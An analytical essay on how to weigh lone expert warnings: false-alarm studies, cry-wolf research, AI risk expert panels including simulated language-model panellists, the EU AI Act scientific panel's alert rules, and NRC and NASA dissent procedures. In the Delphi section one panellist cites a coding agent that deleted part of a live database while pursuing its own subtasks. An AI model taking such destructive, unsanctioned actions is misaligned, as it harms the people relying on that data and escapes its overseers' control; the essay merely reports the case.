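Wakefield's warning had several of the features that make a lone warning worth checking, and it was checked. It came from a specialist with his own patients' records, and other researchers could test it. But evidence that only one expert holds can be false as well as new, so an investigator should ask for the underlying records as well as the expert's summary.

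### Counting alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often argue that governments overreact to imaginary dangers. To find examples, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from academia, industry and campaign groups. They found 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm, then compared each with later scientific reviews.

A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions. The table shows how many cases Hansen and Tickner put in each category.

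| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | 1976 swine flu |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease that officials expected to be as severe in 1971 as it had been in 1970.

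This is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but much weaker evidence for Hansen and Tickner's broader conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. They did not count missed dangers in the same way, and if the risks in all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the total. Their definition also excludes the MMR scare because no regulator restricted the vaccine, although it was plainly a false alarm for the purposes of a panel deciding whether to believe an expert.

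In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox raised a more basic objection to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). According to Cox, the researchers labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they sometimes treated a statistical association as a known cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement. Cox argued that such criteria could classify even an imaginary risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

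Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined an earlier list of 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971, which another researcher had selected. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false alarm rate of 42%, compared with 5% in the study of 88 cases. The two lists cover different kinds of case, but the researchers also seem to have used different standards. For example, the review treats the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner call the evidence unsettled.

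Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was valid. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government officials or campaign groups. The amount of publicity made no difference. The source of a warning is a useful clue, but it would have been misleading in Wakefield's case, because he worked at a London teaching hospital and published in a leading journal. It would also have counted against Rachel Carson, the writer who warned about the pesticide DDT.

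### Why famous cases cannot give a hit rate

None of these collections shows how often lone warnings are right. Historians usually start with a disaster and look for someone who predicted it. If nothing happens, few people check who had warned of a disaster. To find out how often lone warnings are right, a researcher would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, like Venning's list of first reports of side effects.

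Selective memory can make lone warnings seem far more reliable than they are. Suppose experts give 1,000 lone warnings and 20 are correct. If people remember 15 of the correct warnings and 10 of the mistaken ones, 60% of the warnings they remember will be correct, compared with 2% of all the warnings given.

Even when a warning is justified, the harm it predicts often doesn't occur. Challenger's chance of a catastrophic seal failure was about one in eight, according to the 1989 estimate. If the shuttle had landed safely, the engineers' warning would have looked like a false alarm, and few people outside the company might ever have heard of it. A poorly reasoned warning can also come true by luck.

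Knowing the outcome changes how people judge the original decision. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid to guard against a flood. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought the precaution was necessary. Among those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city was negligent for not taking it. Asking a third group to ignore the outcome made almost no difference. An inquiry after a disaster will therefore tend to find that the warning was clearer than it seemed at the time.

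### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

In *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), the former White House security official Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy try to identify what true warnings have in common. In Greek myth, Cassandra could foresee disasters but nobody believed her. According to Big Think, their checklist covers the person who gives the warning, the decision-makers who hear it, the event it predicts and the critics who reject it.

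In a talk at MIT reported by MIT News, Clarke said that people with a legitimate warning ask other experts to prove them wrong. He also said that decision-makers often respond to a warning by asking "Who else believes you?", which is an informal corroboration requirement. Another obstacle is "first occurrence syndrome", his term for dismissing a disaster because nothing like it has happened before. People could easily dismiss catastrophic risks from AI for the same reason.

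But the book draws its lessons from seven case studies that, as Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) notes, feature accurate predictions of disaster. A trait that all seven warners shared might be just as common among people whose warnings were wrong. Experts who believe a false theory can also be persistent, qualified and frustrated that nobody listens. Seven is also a small sample. Even if only 65% of people who warned correctly had a certain trait, there would be about a 5% chance that all seven did.

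If correct warnings are rare, most of the warnings that even a fairly good test selects will be mistaken. Suppose 20 of 1,000 warnings are correct, and the checklist selects 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the mistaken ones. It would select 18 correct warnings and 294 mistaken ones, so about 6% of those selected would be correct. That might be high enough to justify a quick check, but it would not support Clarke's claim in *Cultivating Cassandras* that the experts whom governments now ignore are "very likely to be right".

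Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) finds Clarke and Eddy better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but doubts that they have explained how they do it. A fairer test would have assessors apply the checklist to a mixed set of old warnings without knowing which came true. Until someone does this, the checklist is a better guide to what to ask a dissenter than to whether to believe her.

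### Whether false alarms make people ignore later ones

Earlier calculations assumed that a false alarm does not change how people respond to the next warning. Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for the possibility that false alarms make people take later warnings less seriously. In laboratory experiments in the 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. Each false alarm made the warning system less credible, according to the magazine Nautilus.

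About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which makes them useful for studying the effects of false alarms outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. When the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. This suggests that false alarms have a serious effect, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter.

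In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done in response. The odds that someone took protective action were about 18% lower for every ten percentage points higher the county's false alarm rate was. Yet people did not seem to know how accurate their local warnings were. About 65% said that false alarms rarely or never happened in their area, and respondents' answers were unrelated to the actual rate after controlling for other factors.

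By contrast, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act, perhaps because people who respond to every warning notice more of the false ones. Nearly 90% of warnings were false in the average participant's county, so the rate may have varied too little to reveal an effect.

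Research on floods adds another conflicting result. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, for *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (2026). People who believed false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, but this belief was again unrelated to the actual rate of false alarms. The effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or at ease when a flood didn't come.

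People can also tire of accurate warnings. *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine* tracked 17 million mobile devices through more than 3,000 alerts. People moved quickly to shelter at first but responded less over time, and the accuracy of the alerts could not explain the decline. Reducing false alarms may therefore not be enough if there are very many warnings.

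Missed dangers can also damage trust. Nautilus describes a 2023 experiment in which people paid for protection against simulated extreme seasons. People whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed dangers spent more, whatever the forecast, because they no longer believed predictions of safety. A risk panel that suppresses lone warnings to protect its credibility may still lose it after one serious miss.

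These results are hard to apply directly to AI risk panels, because a household usually has minutes to respond to a tornado warning, while a company can spend days examining an expert's claim. Intensive care may be a closer comparison, since Nautilus reports that repeated false alarms there can make nurses less responsive. Staff who check lone warnings about AI could become less responsive too if the panel sends them hundreds of weak ones. Telling them why each warning deserved a check, even when it proved wrong, might help. In a survey by Trainor and colleagues, about a third of respondents defined a false alarm as a warning without just cause, while others thought a warning could be justified even if no tornado came.

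## How AI risk panels treat minority views now

AI risk panels have too few confirmed warnings to learn from, so what happens to a lone warning depends mostly on how each panel collects and reports its members' views. These methods vary widely. Readers of one large survey can work out how sharply the experts disagreed, while the European Union's scientific panel can send a formal alert only if most of its members vote for it.

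### A Delphi of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Most of this panel was already worried, so a lone warning would have to concern a danger worse than the listed ones or different in kind.

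Experts had little opportunity for either in the questionnaire. The 24 risks came from a classification of 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks, and the first round consisted of ratings, without the open questions that often begin a Delphi. An expert who knew of a new danger could describe it in a comment but could not have colleagues rate it. The categories are also broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from national autonomous weapons programmes to individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools, so the expert with the pathogen warning could only have raised her score for the whole category.

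The scale also stops too low to distinguish the worst warnings. An expert who expected $150 billion in losses from online crime and one who expected human extinction would both have put their points on "catastrophic". At least one expert seems to have been thinking of losses closer to the first, arguing that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. A comment on another risk suggested that the scale might need a level above catastrophic.

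In other respects, the design helps specialists. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, so each of their answers counted for about three times as much as it would have if all 272 had answered. But few members were likely to have seen unreleased systems, since only nine of the 227 whose type of employer is known worked at a frontier AI company.

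The feedback between rounds also helped minority views. Experts saw the raw comments, an AI-written summary of them, and a histogram of everyone's answers, which shows a lone answer that a median would hide. The survey also filled in each expert's previous answers, so a dissenter could keep hers without defending it again, as she would have had to do in the RAND version of Delphi. However, experts could also leave a mistaken answer in place without reading any of the feedback.

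Some dissenters held their position. One rated real estate as far more vulnerable to false information than colleagues did, because so much money changes hands there and fraudsters have sold houses they did not own. Another kept a high rating while conceding that it "may not be consensus". Minority arguments also received replies. When the AI summary mentioned experts who thought AI has no goals of its own, a panellist replied with the example of a coding agent that deleted part of a live database while working through its own list of subtasks. Other experts changed their scores after reading the comments. The paper's text does not report how many outliers moved towards the group, so these examples cannot show whether dissenters more often kept their scores or changed them.

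By the end, 58 of the 272 experts (21%) had dropped out. If dropping out was unrelated to an expert's views, any one dissenter had about a one-in-five chance of leaving. Dissenters who left would have missed the later discussion, but their answers may still have been counted, because the sample sizes for individual risks match the numbers who claimed expertise at the start.

Saeri and colleagues averaged the experts' distributions for the severity of harm rather than applying a consensus threshold, which they thought would hide the experts' uncertainty. In a group of 84, averaging gives a lone expert only a little influence. If she raises her estimated chance of catastrophe from 20% to 100%, the average rises by less than one percentage point.

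The published average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, with a 95% interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how closely the experts agreed. If all 84 answered, an interval this wide implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 29 points, which is more than the average. A spread that large requires some experts to have answered above 60% and others about 10% or less. Saeri and colleagues confirm that disagreement about severity was greatest for catastrophic outcomes. They also put their data online, so anyone can look for the individual answers behind the average.

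The researchers did define consensus for questions about who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to be on the median itself. With 84 experts, eight could be two or more points from the median and the panel would still reach consensus. A supplement gives the second figure as 50%, which is a much weaker test at the end of the scale, because a median of 5 already means that at least half the experts answered 5. This may partly explain why 81% of "extremely vulnerable" ratings reached consensus, compared with 14% of "moderately vulnerable" ones.

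A lone warning was most likely to disappear when the researchers chose which comments to print. They published three to five on each risk, looking for comments that were clear, concrete and distinct from one another. They also required each comment to reflect a pattern seen across several experts, which excludes a warning from the one person who has noticed something new. This requirement makes sense if the aim is to illustrate what the panel thought, but a reader looking for overlooked dangers needs the comments it leaves out.

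The anonymity of the printed comments also creates the opposite problem, because readers can mistake several comments by one expert for independent support. For example, the same remark about criminals' growing use of AI tools appears under three different risks. A careful reader will notice this repetition because the wording is identical, but could miss it if the expert had worded each comment differently.

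### Nine experts on ransomware

The research organisation SaferAI uses a smaller panel and asks for much more detail. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the modelling method described earlier to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies, they approached 43 human experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates under the IDEA protocol, with a reason for each. For example, they estimated how many attackers there would be if AI could solve a given security problem.

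The result is again a mixture that weights every expert equally. The average risk lies above the middle half of the simulated outcomes because a minority of very bad outcomes pulls it up. A chart of only the middle half would have left out those outcomes, which matter most.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts with unusual answers were suitably unsure of themselves. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between how far her best guesses were from the group's average and how wide her ranges were. An expert who gives wider ranges when she disagrees with the group has a high correlation. The nine correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

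Judging a lone warning this way would be harmful. An expert who has tested a system herself has good reason to be confident in an answer far from the group's, but she would get a low score for it. The researchers acknowledge that their reasoning assumes experts with equal access to information, and that the whole group could be far from the truth. They do not use the score to weight anyone's answers.

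Two other odd answers show why organisers still need to question outliers. One expert's estimate of a risk factor for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Neither answer looks like reasoned dissent, and the organiser could probably find out what happened by asking.

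A model can exclude a warning before any expert gives an estimate, which is a harder problem. Murray and colleagues note that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach, and that experts find it hard to allow for extreme losses when asked for an average.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that risk models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so many of them may give a minimum estimate of the total risk. A minimum is good enough for comparing two safeguards but a poor basis for declaring a system safe, which requires an upper limit. If a panel's model leaves out the danger that a lone expert describes, a low estimate is not evidence against her warning.

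The same paper warns that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is often good at others. If an attack has four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 6% of the time. If a single capability decides all four steps, it succeeds 50% of the time. An expert might agree with her colleagues about the chance of each step but be alone in thinking that the steps are linked. A questionnaire that covers each step separately would count her in the majority. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one has succeeded.

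### Language models as panellists

Human experts are expensive and scarce, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight kinds of attack. They gave one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five different professional backgrounds and asked each persona for estimates.

On the ransomware questions, where comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These differences compound in the model, so the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large when calculated from the human experts' estimates. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human panel's distribution developed a longer tail of severe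 outcomes, while the simulated panel's showed no clear pattern.

Losing the tail can also distort the average. In two of the eight cases, espionage by leading state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, the model implied that current AI made attacks less harmful than they would be without AI. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the original data.

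Suppose, for example, that without AI, nine in ten attacks cost $1 million and one in ten costs $50 million, for an average of $5.9 million. A simulated expert then says that AI doubles the usual damage and gives a range of $1 million to $3 million. The average falls to about $2 million, although the expert meant to describe an increase.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, make a stronger case for simulated panels. They ran full Delphi studies with language models as both the experts and the mediator. In one test, panels of five personas predicted how well an AI system would score on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given other systems' scores. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Better models have since replaced both.

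This is good evidence that simulated experts can handle ordinary estimates when the answer resembles cases they already know. On one set of tasks, however, they made their largest errors when the system they were assessing was better than every system in the briefing. Assessing a warning about an unprecedented capability requires the same kind of estimate.

Lorenz and Fritz also measured how much variety the personas add. When they repeated the ransomware study with their own panels, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round. After the personas saw a summary of one another's answers, the gap fell to 0.5 points. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. In a separate test, five copies of a general forecaster gave much the same results as five invented specialists. A panel of five personas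 on one model is therefore closer to one expert than to five, and a second persona's agreement adds very little evidence.

An error in the same study shows the danger. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but on both models, four of the five personas started from the product of the two, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz reported the median, so the fifth persona's answer could not change the result. They found the mistake by reading the personas' reasoning, reworded the question and got estimates much closer to the human ones. The episode supports reading a minority's reasons and shows that two models from different companies can misunderstand a question in the same way.

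In another comparison, human experts noticed a flaw that the simulated panels may have missed. The researchers had measured each security problem's difficulty by the fastest human team's time. The human experts objected that one problem had taken longer than its technical difficulty justified, and they estimated a 30% to 39% chance that an AI able to solve it would help someone develop malware successfully. The simulated panels' estimates were 51% to 61%.

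An organiser also cannot correct simulated experts' estimates just by raising them. Murray and colleagues found that their model gave low figures for quantities, but in Lorenz and Fritz's version of the same study, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher figures than the humans when AI was very capable. Lorenz and Fritz also used their panels to repeat the elicitation of ice-sheet experts that the IPCC drew on in 2021. For 2050, under high warming, both models' medians were about half the human median. For 2300, one was still about half, but the other was nearly as high as the human median.

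Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between different models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread of final-round answers. Publishing only a simulated panel's final round will understate the uncertainty. Some participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that simulating experts was a new and unproven method, but there was also strong interest in testing it.

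Simulated panels may be more useful for examining a lone warning than for producing one. A language model working only from a briefing has no private test results, but an organiser can rerun the panel with different evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet observations from after 2018, one model's medians fell by 11% to 28%. An organiser could likewise run a panel with and without the twelfth expert's laboratory results to see which estimates depend on them. If the estimates don't change, either the results matter little or the model failed to interpret them correctly, and a human specialist would have to decide which.

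### Who counts as the minority

Which views are in the minority depends on whom the organisers recruit. Lorenz and Fritz compare their results with those of two human panels that answered the same questions about AI and malware. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and one panel was consistently lower. A member of the lower panel whose estimates seemed unusually high might have been typical in the other.

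Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Specialists also often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of accurate predictions), so many of the 272 experts would be outliers on a panel of superforecasters.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants included a "concerned" group of specialists, whose median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and a "sceptical" group, mainly superforecasters, whose median was 0.12%. Averaging the two medians gives about 10%, which represents neither group's view.

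The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two sides. Neither side moved far towards the other during the project. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

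This format has an advantage over Delphi for someone with a lone warning because it does not weight views by how many people hold them. Each side has the same chance to explain its view, and both are asked what evidence would matter. But the process takes a lot of time, and the result suggests that discussion may not settle such disputes. Specialists and forecasters who had read each other's arguments still differed by a factor of more than 100.

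Jackson and colleagues treat disagreement between risk models as informative because it can show which assumptions most influence the result. They also point out that models with very different totals may still give the same result about which safeguard would help most. The same could be true of experts. A panel that cannot agree whether a risk is 0.1% or 20% may still agree that a particular test is worth running.

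### The European Union's scientific panel

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The panel can do this when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The alert can lead the Commission to demand documents from the company, test the model, or require the company to change it or even withdraw it from the market.

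*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. It can have up to 60 members, and a member needs more support at each step.

| Step | Members needed on a panel of 60 |
|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | 1 |
| Ask the chair for a hearing with outside experts and others | 3 |
| Ask for information from an AI company | 20 |
| Send an alert | 31 |

An alert requires a majority of all members, so not voting is in effect a vote against it, unless the panel adopts a different way of counting silence. The panel's rules of procedure must cover voting "including through silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Under that procedure, colleagues too busy to respond would help a lone warning pass instead of blocking it.

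The European Commission says it requires a majority because an alert may have serious implications for the company concerned. A low threshold would cause problems on a panel this large. If each of the 60 members independently raised false alarms on 2% of harmless models, 70% of those models would draw at least one false alarm. If one member's alarm were enough for an alert, the AI Office would be investigating most of the models on the market.

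But a majority is much stricter than it needs to be to prevent this. With the same error rate, five or more members would flag a harmless model less than 1% of the time. If each member has a 30% chance of recognising a real danger, 18 of the 60 would flag it on average. Five or more would almost always flag it, but a majority of 31 or more would do so less than once in 2,000 cases.

These figures assume that members judge separately, but the panel can discuss a draft alert before it votes. The member who prepares the alert needs to persuade 30 colleagues that the danger is real, even if none of them found it themselves. The group experiments suggest that she can do this if she can prove her case during the discussion. If she is one of five members who know the relevant field and the other four agree with her, she still needs 26 votes from people outside it.

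Confidentiality could make this harder. When the panel asks a company for information, only the rapporteur (the member in charge of the task) and the contributors, normally two, may see the response. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but if the evidence points to a serious danger, at least 28 people who cannot examine it must vote for the alert.

The panel's independence rules have a similar side effect. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This protects the panel from pressure but excludes many of the people most likely to have seen a dangerous result first. The Commission can partly make up for this by appointing panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

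An alert starts a review but doesn't automatically restrict a model, which makes the Commission's reason less convincing. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to take any of the measures the law allows, and it can close the alert if it decides against them. In the terms used earlier, sending an alert is escalation, but the regulation requires a level of agreement that would be better suited to the later decision about the model.

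The regulation also gives the panel only a limited right to an answer. The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses a request for information, but the article on alerts does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert without acting. The regulation does not mention minority statements, so it gives no formal route to a member whose draft alert wins only 30 votes, or only one. The panel could create a route in its own rules of procedure, which it adopts by simple majority and with the agreement of its secretariat. The AI Office and the Commission's research service jointly provide that secretariat.

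The three-member hearing may be the most useful step for a small minority, because two allies are much easier to find than 30 and a hearing can bring in outside specialists who can judge the evidence. The chair does not have to grant one, but if a hearing takes place, the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. Hearings are poorly suited to dangerous technical details that nobody should discuss in public, such as the laboratory instructions behind the pathogen warning.

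### International reports

Two international bodies report on AI risk, but neither has a formal way to raise an alarm. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their main task is a yearly summary of existing research that informs policy without prescribing it. A yearly summary is a reasonable way to record a disagreement that is already in the scientific literature. It suits a lone warning less well, because the panel has nothing to cite until the expert has written up her test, and AI can change a lot between summaries.

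The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes disagreements in its text. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, acknowledged that its contributors still disagreed on questions large and small. It reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI systems, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

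This is better than a single figure, because no view is lost in an average. But "some experts" could mean two people or fifty, and the phrase does not show whether any of them had evidence that the rest of the panel lacked. The public version of the American intelligence estimate on Iraq had the same weakness.

Jackson and colleagues' account of the workshop has the same problem. It often attributes a concern to "workshop participants", so a reader cannot tell whether one person raised it or nearly all 22 did. This wording protects people who want to speak freely, but it also makes a lone warning look like a common opinion, or the reverse. An official deciding what to investigate first would have to ask the organisers.

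## Formal channels for dissent in safety organisations and AI companies

An AI risk panel can usually publish its result without answering a member who disagrees. Some organisations that work with nuclear reactors or spacecraft must answer a dissenter even if no colleague agrees. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six US agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), distinguishes channels that only report dissent to leaders from those that must also resolve it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA have the main examples of the second kind.

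### How the NRC answers a dissenter

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its differing professional opinion process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island meltdown. Employees and contractors can use it to challenge a technical, legal or policy position the agency has already adopted. A separate "non-concurrence" process, created in 2006, covers drafts still under review.

Under a directive from the NRC (2023), dissenters normally discuss the problem informally first. If that fails, they submit a form that says which position they dispute, what might happen if the agency keeps it and what they would do instead. They can also suggest reviewers. Someone who wants confidentiality can submit the form through a manager who acts as a go-between, but the agency does not accept anonymous forms.

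A programme manager screens the form and can reject an old complaint that contains no significant new information. The complaint does not need corroboration. If a last attempt at an informal settlement fails, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from the dissenter's list. Panel members should have no authority over the dissenter and, as far as possible, should not have helped form the disputed position.

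The panel first writes a summary of the issues and asks the dissenter to agree to it, which makes it harder for reviewers to answer a weaker version of the warning. Reviewers are also told to ignore the dissenter's qualifications and motives. This protects junior staff, although what the dissenter was in a position to observe can still be relevant evidence.

The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and must explain it to the dissenter in writing. Leaving the decision to this person is a weakness, because they may have to admit that their own office was wrong. According to POGO, the Department of Energy is stricter and requires a manager to get a senior official's approval before departing from the panel's recommendations.

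NRC employees, but not contractors, can appeal within 15 business days, usually to the agency's most senior career official. After the case closes, the dissenter can ask the agency to publish the file, and managers decide how much to release. Dissenters must still carry out any work that follows from a decision they opposed.

Under the 2023 directive, the agency aimed to decide within 135 business days, or about six months, and to settle any appeal within another 77. POGO reports that most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the target was 120.

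Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for a decision to 11 to 21 business days. Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool ranks each case by its importance for safety. A shorter process is more useful to someone who objects a month before a reactor restarts or an AI model is released. But the panel alone used to have 75 business days to write its report, and both trials of the faster approach used the non-concurrence process. It is too early to know whether reviewers can properly check an unfamiliar claim in three weeks. Ranking cases first is also risky when the dispute is about how serious a danger is, because a danger that most staff underestimate could get a low rank and a quick review.

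### How often staff use it, and what it changes

Letting any employee start a review has not overwhelmed managers with complaints. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, although the agency makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. From 2010 to 2018, staff used the differing professional opinion process a little over three times a year and the non-concurrence process almost 15 times a year. The two processes together now receive about ten cases a year or fewer.

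Low use of a formal dissent channel could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, or that they are afraid to file. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, concludes that case numbers can rise or fall for good or bad reasons and so do not measure how well the process works.

How often dissenters changed the result is less clear. The NRC had issued 24 decisions by 2014 but did not report how many favoured the dissenter. It surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there, and seven of the nine who replied said the process had added value to the final decision. Adding value could mean anything from reversing the decision to explaining it more clearly. POGO found that changes or clarifications to policy were not uncommon. In 2019, for example, an employee appealed after managers rejected a dissent about reactor fuel, and the agency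 then clarified its policies and changed some procedures.

Most of the people Harrison interviewed agreed that the agency should keep both processes even if neither ever changed a decision, because staff ought to be able to get a formal answer. Fairness to employees is a good reason to keep such a process, but a company that wanted it to catch catastrophes would need to know how many it caught.

### What happened to those who dissented

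All nine dissenters who replied to the survey in 2014 said that management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and six had received an award. However, the survey left out anyone who had quit, and other surveys were much less favourable.

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covers a survey of staff who had filed formal objections. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities and 25% thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32% said managers had fully considered their views before deciding. POGO reports that every respondent to a 2016 survey of people who had submitted differing professional opinions described a negative consequence.

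These groups are small, and the NRC withheld the number of respondents to protect their identities, so "every respondent" may mean very few people. The respondents also reported what they believed had happened. According to an internal study in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), an earlier audit by the agency's inspector general confirmed that several dissenters had received lower ratings soon after they objected, but could not establish that the objections were the cause.

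Fear can silence people even where retaliation is rare. In a 2015 survey of all NRC staff, 77% thought it was safe to speak up, compared with 45% in 1998. About 62% would have been willing to use one of the two dissent processes, 15% would not and 23% were undecided. Of the unwilling, 82% feared negative consequences. If only one specialist has seen a danger and she is typical of the staff, there is about a 12% chance (82% of 15%) that fear will keep her from using a dissent process. The true figure could be higher, because nobody asked the undecided staff for their reasons.

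Managers' attitudes can make this worse. Troy Pruett, a senior regional manager who had filed a dissent, wrote in 2017 that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs".

### NASA's formal dissent

NASA introduced its formal dissent process after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement important enough for higher-level managers to review promptly. Specialists in engineering, safety and health, whom NASA calls technical authorities, guide the dispute through the process.

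At NASA, the two sides write a joint memo, with no review panel. The memo defines the issue, lists the facts they agree on, and gives each side's reasons and recommendation. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of training slides, the memo goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. In an urgent case, the two sides can present their arguments orally. A dissenter who loses can appeal up the chain of command as far as the Administrator, who runs the agency, and POGO reports that this has happened at least twice. The officials who approved the Challenger launch never heard the engineers' objection, and a written memo with notice to a second level would make such a failure less likely.

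The joint memo makes both sides separate facts from judgments, so a manager can see whether they disagree about a test result or about how much risk to accept. But the outcome depends heavily on one manager, and a dissenter who writes badly has no panel to investigate on her behalf.

NASA usually puts the disputed decision on hold. A manager can go ahead anyway, but only by acknowledging the risk and accepting responsibility for it. One person can therefore delay a decision but not veto it, and if the warning proves correct, it is clear who overrode it. The process has no fixed deadline, and two cases that a NASA safety manager helped with took between four and seven months.

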